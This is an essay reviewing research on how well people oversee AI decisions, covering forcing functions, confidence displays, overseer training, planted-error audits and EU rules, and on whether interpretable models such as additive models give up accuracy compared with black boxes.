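Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its substitutes by listing their carbohydrate savings and similarity in flavour. In the ordinary versions, people saw all this immediately. In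 the first forcing version, they had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table covers only the first step, picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
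| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing functions clearly made people better at catching the AI's mistakes, and worked about equally well. But accuracy over all meals hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing function picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

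The forcing functions also did not undo the harm of bad advice. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who never saw its answer did nearly twice as well as people given forcing functions. For the complete decision, including the substitute, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that may be due to chance.

Forcing functions also take time and may be less popular with users. A 30-second wait on each of 60 files takes up half an hour of an officer's day. Participants rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. People who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a bank that let its staff vote on the interface could easily end up with the one that leads them to miss the most mistakes.

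The benefit may also depend on who the overseer is. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy mental effort. Among those who enjoy it, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct decisions when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at picking the ingredient.

An experiment on doctors suggests why deciding before seeing an AI's advice might help. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes how doctors made diagnoses after reading advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a person. People had written all of it. Bad advice led to worse diagnoses whichever label it carried. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet made up their own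 minds, rather than because they were deferring to a machine. If so, whether doctors reach their own view before seeing the advice matters more than what they are told about the AI.

Later experiments with gentler prompts have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people first used an AI's suggestions alone and then with an added feature. Neither prompts to reflect on their own confidence nor more detailed reasoning substantially improved their judgement of when to follow the AI. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on diabetes prediction in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Asking people to think seems less dependable than designing the task so that they have to think, but these experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

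### Showing evidence or confidence

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, has proposed a larger change, which he calls "evaluative AI". The person names the options she is considering, and the system shows the evidence for and against each without recommending one. The loan officer might ask about lending the full amount, lending half or refusing, and see which facts in the file favour or count against each choice. She has no recommendation to rubber-stamp, and she can compare the options, which is hard when an explanation covers only the one the AI recommends.

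Reading the evidence on three options takes longer than reading one score, so the system would save the bank less time. The officer would also still depend on the model to determine what counts as evidence. If it overvalues postcodes, it will list the applicant's postcode as a point against her, and the officer may believe it. Participants in *Engaging with AI* appreciated comparisons between options but didn't necessarily rely on the AI more appropriately. This is only weak evidence against Miller's proposal, because the participants also saw the AI's recommendation, which he wants to remove.

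A confidence figure is much easier to add. *First Impressions* cites an experiment in which showing the AI's confidence helped people match their trust to its accuracy. But better-matched trust doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In one of the ordinary versions of the meal experiment, people saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and they did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

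Like a developer's warning about applicants with short credit histories, confidence figures may be more useful for deciding which files to open. But an officer who opens only the files with the lowest confidence figures will miss every mistake the system made with high confidence.

The choice of system can also change how much checking people have to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who looked only at accuracy could unknowingly choose the system that needs about a third more review.

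Showing people more information about an AI's advice can improve their results without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that drew on several kinds of input and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice based on each kind of input, explanations, or both. People followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of cases with the simplest display and 66.9% with the fullest. But people with the fuller displays were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their results improved because they followed the AI more often, and following it every time would have been right in 75% of cases.

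### Training, time and authority

How much training helps overseers depends on what they learn. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a mistake in the agent's code that the supplied checks didn't detect. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 planted mistakes for which there were results. The seven who rated themselves advanced in the programming language fixed 57%, and the six who rated themselves beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

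So an overseer's knowledge of the work probably matters more than her knowledge of AI. Barot's account of the experiment on antidepressants, which the EDPS also cites, suggests the same. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine-learning systems followed the recommendations less often, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

Warning people about their biases has a limited effect too. Green cites research showing that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interrupting doctors at the moment of decision worked better than teaching them about bias beforehand. Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues told the programmers after three tasks how their solutions had done, and the share of planted mistakes the programmers fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51%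 in the second. But all the programmers got this feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement.

Even skilled overseers need enough time to decide and must be able to disagree safely. Barot reports that people who must decide very quickly stay close to the algorithm's suggestions. They also have a reason to follow it if they would be blamed for mistakes made by overriding it, while errors made by following it would be blamed on the algorithm. If people routinely follow an algorithm, courts may treat its output as the decision. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that credit scores from the German company SCHUFA could count as fully automated decisions, even though a bank employee formally approved or refused each loan. Barot says the employees relied on the scores so consistently that their involvement wasn't meaningful.

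These studies are good evidence that hurry and fear make oversight worse. They are much weaker evidence for any particular remedy, such as a limit of 40 files a day, because none of them tested whether giving overseers a lighter workload or more authority helps them catch more mistakes.

### What overseers ask for

Human-centred design starts by asking and watching the people who do the work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience. In four groups of three, the participants spent 20 minutes checking an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this slower than grading without an AI, and many felt frustrated or useless.

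The groups then designed better screens on paper. They added figures for the AI's confidence and filters to find borderline cases, such as students who had just failed. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it tempted them to regrade everything. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing the strangest answers with colleagues.

Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on work design, which studies how the content and organisation of a job affect the people who do it. They produced twelve considerations for designers, including varied work, a clear role, feedback, contact with colleagues and a manageable load. These are sensible, and they address whether anyone can bear to do the job for months, which the law ignores. But nobody tested whether the paper screens would help people catch mistakes, and what overseers enjoy may not make them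 effective. The researchers also warn that an AI with a human-like personality could increase bias.

Researchers have since tried some of these ideas in real work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. In week nine the researchers introduced six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors, and a revision of the AI's instructions based on the tutors' comments.

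Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, and seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. They still doubted that their work mattered, with some reason, since their comments changed the AI only once all term. The researchers conclude that an interface can't compensate if what overseers report doesn't affect what the system does next. That seems right, and it would also apply to a loan officer whose overrides go into a log nobody reads. But the study had no comparison group and measured how the tutors experienced their work, so it can't show whether they got better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

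In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) present a framework that extends oversight beyond the individual overseer. It came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they divide the work into at least three layers. At the bank, the loan officer would correct individual scores as they came in. An analyst would look for patterns over weeks, such as growing errors for applicants with short credit histories, and have the model retrained. A compliance officer would enforce the law and the bank's contract with the developer. This improves on asking one person to catch everything, because many faults, including most kinds of discrimination, can't be seen in a single file.

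For each layer, the framework covers whether overseers can get, notice and interpret the relevant information, and whether they can intervene in time. Gaube and colleagues turned these questions into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other, so the template can expose gaps in a plan. Individual parts of the template draw on experiments, but the whole rests on expert judgement. Gaube and colleagues tested whether people could use it, but not whether using it led overseers to catch more errors.

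### Who should have to prove that oversight works?

Green thinks that better screens and training could improve oversight somewhat, but that governments should have to show that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and found that they assume people can provide this oversight. Most of the evidence suggested that people can't do so reliably.

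If that is so, Green argues, a rule requiring human oversight can be worse than no rule. An agency that wants to use an algorithm the public considers inaccurate or unfair can promise that a person will review every decision. This weakens the objections without improving the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the reviewer.

Green's main example is a decision by the Wisconsin Supreme Court about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court had doubts about such tools but allowed judges to use them in sentencing as long as the judges kept their discretion. Green replies that judges often defer to the tools' scores without noticing, so their discretion doesn't remove the problems that worried the court. He also finds the court's reasoning circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence has no use.

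Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system, and blame moved down the ranks. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The same chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective probably should have done better, but the force's leaders had chosen to give him such an unreliable tool.

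Green wants agencies to show in writing, before they use an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they propose. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is good, Green would let it decide mostly by itself, since too much human involvement could make the results worse.

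The claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too sweeping, since the Siemens factory workers caught nearly all of the AI's mistakes when they had heatmaps. But that strengthens the case for Green's remedy, because if oversight works in some places and fails in others, it makes sense to check before relying on it. A better objection is that his procedure requires evidence only for new systems. An agency whose staff make slow and biased decisions by hand could carry on without having to prove anything. Green does say that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping things as they are, but his proposal doesn't force the agency to change them.

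One part of his argument doesn't depend on evidence about overseers. If an algorithm violates people's rights even when it is accurate, as critics say of predictive policing, perfect oversight would only make it look more respectable.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

The AI Act doesn't require the proof that Green wants. Before the Act was adopted, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that developers of high-risk systems should have to run randomised trials of human oversight as part of the pre-sale assessment. If people could not prevent a system's biases, the developer would have to change the system or keep it off the market. Article 14, as adopted, requires developers to make effective oversight possible but does not require such trials.

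*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether a company complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and correct bad outputs.

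In the experiment with the coding agent, the programmers were told in their instructions that passing the supplied checks didn't guarantee correct code, so an auditor could have confirmed that they had been warned. They still missed 43 of the 71 planted mistakes. Asking them about their work would not have revealed the problem either, because in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

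A bank could run a similar test by slipping altered files into the loan officer's queue. In some, the score might be based on an income with a missing digit, or on another person's bankruptcy. The bank would already know that these scores were wrong, so it would avoid one of the main obstacles to measuring oversight in lending, which is having to wait years to see who repaid. It would also need to include files with scores it knows to be sound, since an officer who rejected every score would otherwise get full marks.

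Such a test takes a long time to do well. If an officer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. Planting many errors at once would make her unusually alert, but if the bank planted an error in only one of every 100 files and she handled 40 files a day, she would need 125 working days to see 50 errors. Ten officers could do it in under three weeks, but the bank would then learn the team's overall rate rather than hers.

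Langer and colleagues raise further difficulties. Companies would need people who can run such studies, which small firms may lack. Results from one setting may not carry over to another, and it isn't clear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Some errors also have no agreed definition. A missing digit is a mistake, but people disagree about what makes a set of loan decisions unfair, and the definitions can conflict. A planted-error test therefore works best for mistakes that someone has already thought of. Langer and colleagues suggest that auditors start with a checklist and turn to experiments when its results are unclear.

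That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear but wrong result, as it would have with the programmers. It might be better to reserve experiments for the systems that could do the most harm, regardless of their checklist results.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, includes some testing. It is for EU institutions to assess themselves, and it states that it is not a formal test of compliance. Many of its items concern the overseer's job. Operators should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they oversee. They should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and their training should include known failures. The checklist also includes explanations, in the form of confidence scores and plain-language reasons, as one item among several dozen.

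Under other items, institutions should record and analyse every override, test how well operators decide without the system, and regularly inject anomalies to see how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided that this harms nobody. The EDPS intends the anomalies partly to keep people attentive. The programmers' results suggest that this effect may be brief. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code had come in between. These numbers are small, but an institution that injected an anomaly once a month would probably learn something about its operators without keeping them alert.

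The EDPS wants at least two people to review high-stakes decisions independently, but the hiring case in Gaube and colleagues' framework shows how two overseers can each rely on the other. Independent review should help if the institution can keep each reviewer from knowing what the other has decided.

The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent intervention to work properly isn't ready for use. But it doesn't say how often is too often, or what share of the injected anomalies operators should catch. An institution whose staff caught a third of them could still mark the exercise as completed.

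## Does an explainable model predict less accurately?

If loan officers miss most of the errors that a bank plants in their files, the bank could try giving them a model they can understand. The usual objection is that such models predict less accurately. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, for example, says that machine learning often involves a trade-off between performance and explainability.

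The objection that explainability lowers accuracy combines two claims: that interpretable models are less accurate than black-box models, and that any duty to explain decisions lowers accuracy. The second claim is ordinarily wrong, because such a duty affects accuracy only when someone has to change the model to meet it. If a bank adds SHAP explanations to its black-box model, every applicant gets the same score as before. The explanations cost money and may be unfaithful, but they don't make the predictions worse.

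### The case against black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known critic of the trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with a row for each applicant and columns for income and debts. She writes that neural networks often do no better than much simpler models when such data is well prepared. She reprints a graph from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but its axes have no numbers and the curve is not based on data.

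Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the program that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use in sentencing. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. She compares it with a model made by an algorithm that searches for a short, accurate list of rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

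This is strong evidence against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. So the comparison shows that a secret model was no better than a public one. She also says that standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending about as well as interpretable ones, which bears more directly on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

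Rudin also argues that a complicated model loses accuracy in use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A judge who could read the COMPAS model would also see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current charge and would allow for that, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about the omission.

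She prefers interpretable models partly because she distrusts post-hoc explanations, but people can share that distrust and still believe in the trade-off. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, call explainable AI "fool's gold", yet they think that an interpretable model is sometimes less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and would rather face that loss of accuracy openly.

### Why a simple model often does as well

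Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error, or "loss", is within a small margin ε of the best:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L* is the loss and *f\** is the model with the lowest loss. Suppose a bank tests its models on 1,000 past applicants and the best one is right 80% of the time. Chance alone moves that figure by about a percentage point, so a model that scored 79% might well come first on the next 1,000 applicants. The bank has little reason to prefer either model for its accuracy, and if one is simple enough to fit on an index card, the bank could choose that one.

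*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova et al., 2023) explains why a simple model that predicts about as well as a complicated one is likely to exist when outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can end up differently. Some borrowers default because they lose their jobs, which nobody could have predicted from their applications. This luck makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. A complicated model can fit the luck in its training data, and then it does worse on new applicants. The analyst notices and switches to a simpler kind of model. A larger share of these simpler models are nearly as accurate as the best one available, and some of those are probably simpler still.

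The last step rests on a geometrical argument. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) imagines a ball of similar models around one good model. If the good model is a wiggly curve and the ball is large enough, the ball also contains smoother curves that are good models too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler model with about the same accuracy exists.

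*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) mentions an exception to the theory. If a complicated rule determines the outcome with no randomness, a simple model gains nothing by ignoring detail. The theory also doesn't provide a way to find the simple model, which can be computationally very hard. In 2001 Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading his own 1984 method, which built trees by rules of thumb. Computers can now search for the best small tree and often find one within minutes.

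Whether a model counts as "about as accurate" depends on ε, the allowed difference in accuracy. A difference of one percentage point is hard to detect in a test on 1,000 applicants, but a lender that handles a million applications a year would make 10,000 more mistakes.

### Results on tables of data

The strongest interpretable models for tables are usually additive models. They work like a scorecard, except that the points for each feature come from a curve:

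$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The first sum contains the curves for single features, and the optional second sum contains maps for pairs of features, such as income and age. A person can look at each curve. The curve for age, for example, can show that the risk of reoffending falls as people get older and then levels off, which a straight line cannot express.

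*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The researchers compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets, tuning all of them carefully over 68,500 runs. They found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Choosing an interpretable model therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, though it may on some datasets.

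The accuracy lost by using an explainable model can depend on how accuracy is measured. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained models for two public tasks. One was predicting which of about 1,000 Portuguese pupils would fail, so that schools could offer them tutoring. The other was predicting which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors knew which to visit. For both tasks, they assumed that staff could handle only a quarter of the list, so the last column gives the share of correct predictions among the cases the model ranked highest.

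| | Accuracy, all cases | Correct among the top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, best black-box model | 89% | 77% |
| Pupils, best interpretable model | 88% | 77% |
| Houses, best black-box model | 89% | 85% |
| Houses, best interpretable model | 88% | 78% |

The interpretable models' overall accuracy is lower by one percentage point or less, but the difference can still matter to a tax office. If its assessors had time to visit 5,000 houses, they would find about 4,250 expensive ones with the black-box model and 3,900 with the interpretable one. However, the interpretable models were decision trees and linear formulas, and an additive model might have closed some of the gap.

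Black-box models for tables have also improved. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, compares 16 models on 51 datasets. The best neural networks did as well as or better than boosted decision trees, long the strongest method for tables. On small tables, so did "foundation models", which are already trained on many other tables. Combining several models improved predictions further but made them even harder to follow.

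*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared one of these foundation models, TabPFN, with interpretable models on small datasets where the task was to predict a number. Six models were ranked on each dataset, with 1 as the best, and TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63. The Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model, came second with 2.26, ahead of the boosted trees of XGBoost with 3.30. Linear regression (4.33) and an ordinary decision tree (4.78) ranked much lower. Ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were, and the datasets had fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 columns, so a bank with hundreds of thousands of customers can't conclude much from these results.

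Jia and colleagues also used the black box, TabPFN, to improve the interpretable additive model. They used it to find features that mattered in combination, then added the four most useful combinations to the additive model. A bank could do the same and still make its lending decisions without the black box.

Results from Koike (2026), in *BAM*, show that combinations can matter a great deal. The table gives results for two of the six datasets. For bike rentals, the figure is the typical error in the number of bikes, so lower is better. For diabetes, it is the chance that the model rates a random person with diabetes as higher risk than a random person without it, so higher is better.

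| | Bike rentals, error | Diabetes, correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 141.9 | 82.5% |
| Additive model, single features only | 99.8 | 82.9% |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 49.4 | 83.1% |
| Koike's simplified pairs | 66.0 | 82.4% |

For diabetes, a linear formula is nearly as accurate as any other model in the table, as the theory about noise predicts. Bike rentals are more regular. Eight in the morning is presumably busy on working days and quiet on Sundays, but a model that gives the hour its own curve has to use the same curve for both days. Letting the model combine pairs of variables, such as the hour and the type of day, halves the error.

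Koike mainly argues that the most accurate additive models are hard to read. Their curves are jagged and their maps are full of small bumps, so an expert cannot tell whether they make sense. Koike therefore allows only 15 components, each a single smooth hill or valley on a map of at most two features. On bike rental data, this restricted model's error is about a third higher than the best additive model's. This is a trade-off between accuracy and readability, although both models count as interpretable.

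A readable model may also be only one of many that are about equally accurate. Researchers who fitted additive models to the COMPAS data in different ways got similar accuracy but very different curves, and one set of curves suggested no racial bias while others did not. This variety of accurate models, known as the Rashomon effect, makes it easier to find a simple one, but it also means that an overseer should hesitate to treat one model's curves as facts about the world.

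### Images, speech and language

The accuracy gap is large when each input means little by itself. A single pixel gives almost no information about whether a photograph shows a chair, and moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel even though the chair is still in view. An additive model that gives points for each pixel can't handle this well. Speech and language pose a similar problem. A recording consists of thousands of air pressure measurements per second, and in a text, "not" can reverse the meaning of a word several lines away. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together, and that deep neural networks are usually best where data are plentiful.

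Rudin accepts this, and in her 2025 paper she attributes it to the absence of noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complicated model can keep getting closer to the right answer instead of fitting random variation. She adds that neural networks haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". The results for TabPFN and in *TabArena* suggest that this claim is now too strong, although they don't show that the gains on noisy data are large.

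In 2018 she was more hopeful about images, and argued that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. For example, a network might classify a bird by comparing it with known cases and display the comparison. This is useful, but it shows a person only which cases the network matched. How the network calculated their similarity remains as hard to follow as before. No fully interpretable model performs nearly as well as a modern language model at answering questions or writing code.

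A rule requiring interpretable models everywhere would reduce accuracy only slightly in lending, but it would rule out most uses of AI on scans and documents. Those systems can have serious hidden faults too. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on images from one kind of machine. Regulators could either allow such a system and rely on post-hoc methods, which might reveal its use of the printed word, or prohibit it.

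### Accuracy with an overseer

Comparing only the models' accuracy leaves out the errors that human overseers catch. In a hypothetical example, a black-box model makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases and an interpretable one makes 100. If overseers catch 10% of the black box's errors, 72 remain. If being able to read the interpretable model lets them catch 35% of its errors, 65 remain, so the less accurate model leads to fewer uncorrected errors.

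The two come out equal when overseers catch 28% of the interpretable model's errors, since 100 × (1 − 0.28) = 72. In general, if the black box makes *B* errors and the interpretable model *I*, and overseers catch a share *b* of the black box's errors, the break-even rate is

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{B}{I}\,(1 - b)$$

The required rate rises quickly with the gap between the models. In the table, overseers always catch 10% of the black box's errors.

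| Errors of the black box | Errors of the interpretable model | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 120 | 17.5% |
| 80 | 100 | 28% |
| 20 | 200 | 91% |

The first row corresponds to the overall accuracy of Bell's models, and the last row to a task such as recognising images. At 91%, the overseer does most of the work herself.

This calculation assumes that overseers never overturn a right output, which favors whichever model makes them intervene more. The interpretable model in the example gets 900 cases right. If reading it leads overseers to overturn 7 of those, less than 1%, total errors rise from 65 to 72 and the model's advantage is gone. In the experiments on explanations, overseers often overturned a much larger share of right outputs.

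### Does a readable model help people catch mistakes?

There is little evidence that overseers reach such catch rates because they can read the model, and one of the best-known experiments found the opposite. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018; final version 2021) varied how many features a model used and whether people could see its workings, then measured whether people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it and whether they noticed the model's errors.

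The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the weight the model gave to each feature, while others saw only its estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But they didn't follow it more closely when that would have helped, and people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that these apartments were unusual.

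This result matters because a linear model with two features is about as interpretable as a model can be, and its explanation is perfectly faithful. The participants were laypeople working online, and an estate agent might have used the weights better. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against assuming that an interpretable model raises the catch rate. If interpretability lowered the rate from 10% to 5%, the interpretable model in the example would leave 95 errors uncaught, and the bank would have been better off with the black box.

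Bell and colleagues recruited people from the relevant fields, 168 from school education and 168 from property rental. Each worked with one black-box and one interpretable model. They predicted how the model would classify a particular pupil or house, and named the feature that most influenced the model's classifications overall. On average they did no better with the interpretable models, and they found those models more confusing. When shown a diagram of a decision tree, many named the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important.

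These results are limited evidence about oversight. All participants, including those using a black-box model, received a list of the most important features, and some black-box users also saw SHAP explanations. Participants spent about 10 minutes on the whole survey. They also didn't have to catch errors, and a person can predict what a model will do without knowing whether it is right. Still, the results undermine the assumption that a model is understandable because it is a type that researchers call interpretable.

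The best evidence for readable models comes from people studying a model before anyone uses it. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist, and colleagues described the standard example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a set of readable rules learned from the same records included one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

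Doctors knew this rule was dangerously wrong as a guide to treatment. Asthmatics with pneumonia had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home. The neural network had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern, along with others nobody could see, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model that was about as accurate as black-box models. It also learned the asthma pattern, but an expert could remove the pattern by editing one part of the model.

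Testing the neural network more thoroughly on hospital records would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatics in those records survived more often. Learning this pattern improved the model's test accuracy but would have made it deadly to use on patients. Tests can therefore overstate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model when part of the black box's advantage comes from patterns that will not hold once people act on its predictions.

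Reading the model exposed the fault here because a doctor could recognise the rule as absurd. If the model had relied on something less familiar, such as an unusual combination of blood values, the doctors might have accepted the rule. A graph of how the neural network's predictions changed with asthma might also have revealed the fault without an interpretable model, although someone would first have had to think of checking asthma.

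Rudin's team predicted manhole fires and explosions on New York's electricity grid from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The engineers could read the simpler models, so they were able to point out errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm did. This is Rudin's own account of one project, without a comparison group, but it describes a plausible way for interpretability to increase accuracy.

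In the loan example, if experts who read the interpretable model find and remove a faulty pattern behind 30 of its 100 errors, 70 remain. That is fewer than the 72 left by the black box and its overseers, even if the loan officers then catch none. The developer's analysts and the bank's own experts, who have time to study the whole model, may therefore benefit more from a readable model than loan officers, who see one file at a time.

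### Simple models or targeted audits

A regulator might also want simple models to control what lenders do. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) examines when this is worth the loss of accuracy. In its economic model, a lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller gap in approvals between ethnic groups. The regulator cannot fully understand a complicated model. She can either allow only models simple enough for her to control completely, or allow any model and set conditions on a short summary of it. The summary is a linear formula that describes the model's predictions using a few chosen features.

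Suppose a lender and a regulator disagree only about home-equity credit lines. The lender counts them in an applicant's favour because borrowers who have them usually repay, while the regulator counts them against the applicant because those borrowers default in recessions. If the regulator can set how the model treats credit lines, she has no reason to restrict how it uses anything else. Banning complicated models would also settle the disagreement, but it would sacrifice useful predictions.

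Blattner and colleagues prove a general version. Let *f* be the lender's ideal model, *fᴾ* the regulator's, *x₁* the features in the summary and *x₂* the features that a simple model would use. For disagreements of this kind, allowing complicated models with a condition on the summary is better for the regulator if and only if

$$\min_{\beta}\, E\bigl[(f - f^{P} - x_1^\top \beta)^2\bigr] \;<\; \min_{\beta}\, E\bigl[(f^{P} - x_2^\top \beta)^2\bigr]$$

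The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, which the lender can settle in its own favour. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple formula can't express. Rules requiring simple models make sense when the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or when a simple model would be close to the regulator's ideal, as Rudin thinks it often is.

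A second result is that the regulator does better when the summary uses the features that best capture her disagreement with the lender, even if they matter little to the average score. If she is worried about ethnic gaps, these are the features that best predict an applicant's ethnic group. Tools like SHAP usually show what drives the predictions overall instead.

Blattner and colleagues tested whether an explainable model predicts less accurately, using about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. They compared a black box made of boosted trees with a simple linear formula that used five variables. Lenders approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85%. A "general" audit used the five features that best explained repayment, and a "targeted" audit used the five that best predicted minority status. They measured error as the average squared difference between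 prediction and outcome.

| | Approval gap, in percentage points | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, no rules | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Black box, general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Black box, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

Under the targeted audit, the model had no gap in approvals and still predicted better than either simple model, though its error was about 10% higher than without any rules. Having to explain a model does not reduce its accuracy, but accuracy can fall if the rules also dictate what the explanation must show.

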